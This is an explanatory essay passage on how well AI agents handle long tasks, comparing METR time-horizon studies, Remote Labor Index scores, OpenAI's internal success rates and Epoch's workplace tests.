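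METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. Long trajectories should help with that, but agents have improved at it anyway. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons* links this progress to reinforcement learning. Its author calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning came to take up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If growth does slow, a shortage of demonstrations will be only one possible explanation.

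It is also unclear how much harder a task becomes for an AI system as the time it takes people increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Some of the early progress was therefore easier than it looked. The analysis gives no sign of a sudden jump in difficulty at longer lengths, but METR had few tasks long enough to reveal one.

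METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

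Recordings of long projects might teach skills like deciding what is worth testing, so this is probably the best evidence that agents' training is still missing something. It doesn't show that only recordings could supply it.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work than METR's software tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the combined value of the index's 240 projects at $144,000, or $600 each on average. Professionals needed 11.5 hours for the median project and 28.9 hours on average, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. An agent's score is the share of projects on which judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's.

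When Hu compared agents with self-driving in 2015, he cited a score of 2.5%, which is now badly out of date.

| Date | Best system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Clark (2026) gives the first two scores and their dates in *Import AI 464*. Hinchcliffe takes the third from comparisons that Anthropic published, in which Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The top score has doubled about four times in 13 months. That rate can't continue, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

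Some of the improvement came from better test conditions. For the models it tested in mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety used stronger agent software, allowed up to 24 hours per project, and added a second agent that criticised the first one's work and sent it back for revision. Even so, agents have improved a lot in a year on the measure that Hu chose, while self-driving took most of a decade from 2015 to reach a million driverless miles.

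Success rates on the index didn't fall as projects took people longer, and if anything they rose slightly. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. If length isn't what makes a project hard, a developer might do better to record the particular skills that models lack than to buy month-long recordings. But the median project took 11.5 hours, so few of them can be anywhere near a month long.

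These tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Scale Labs leaves out projects that require dealing with a client or take a long time to evaluate. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

### Work inside companies

Agents do worse on the work that employees actually give them. OpenAI estimates how often they complete its own research tasks unaided:

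| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The results also vary by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. He estimates that the time horizon at an 80% success rate is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than the horizons he extrapolates from METR's data. Part of the gap arises because METR's task times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Even a full tenfold correction would leave a gap of three to four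 times.

Staff at the research group Epoch AI ran a similar test on tasks they do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested the two newer models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

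These failures may have causes other than a lack of demonstrations. Naam's 16-minute figure already includes an adjustment for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, but nobody knows exactly how large that adjustment should be.

OpenAI's figures suggest that agents are catching up on longer tasks. In March they succeeded on four-to-eight-hour tasks 57% as often as on two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October 76% as often. If each further doubling in length reduced success by the same proportion as in October, agents would already complete about 10% of month-long projects. This is a long extrapolation from two data points, and researchers presumably give agents the long tasks that suit them best. But even a success rate of a few per cent would let a developer collect month-long trajectories from agents, if somebody could reliably recognise the successes.
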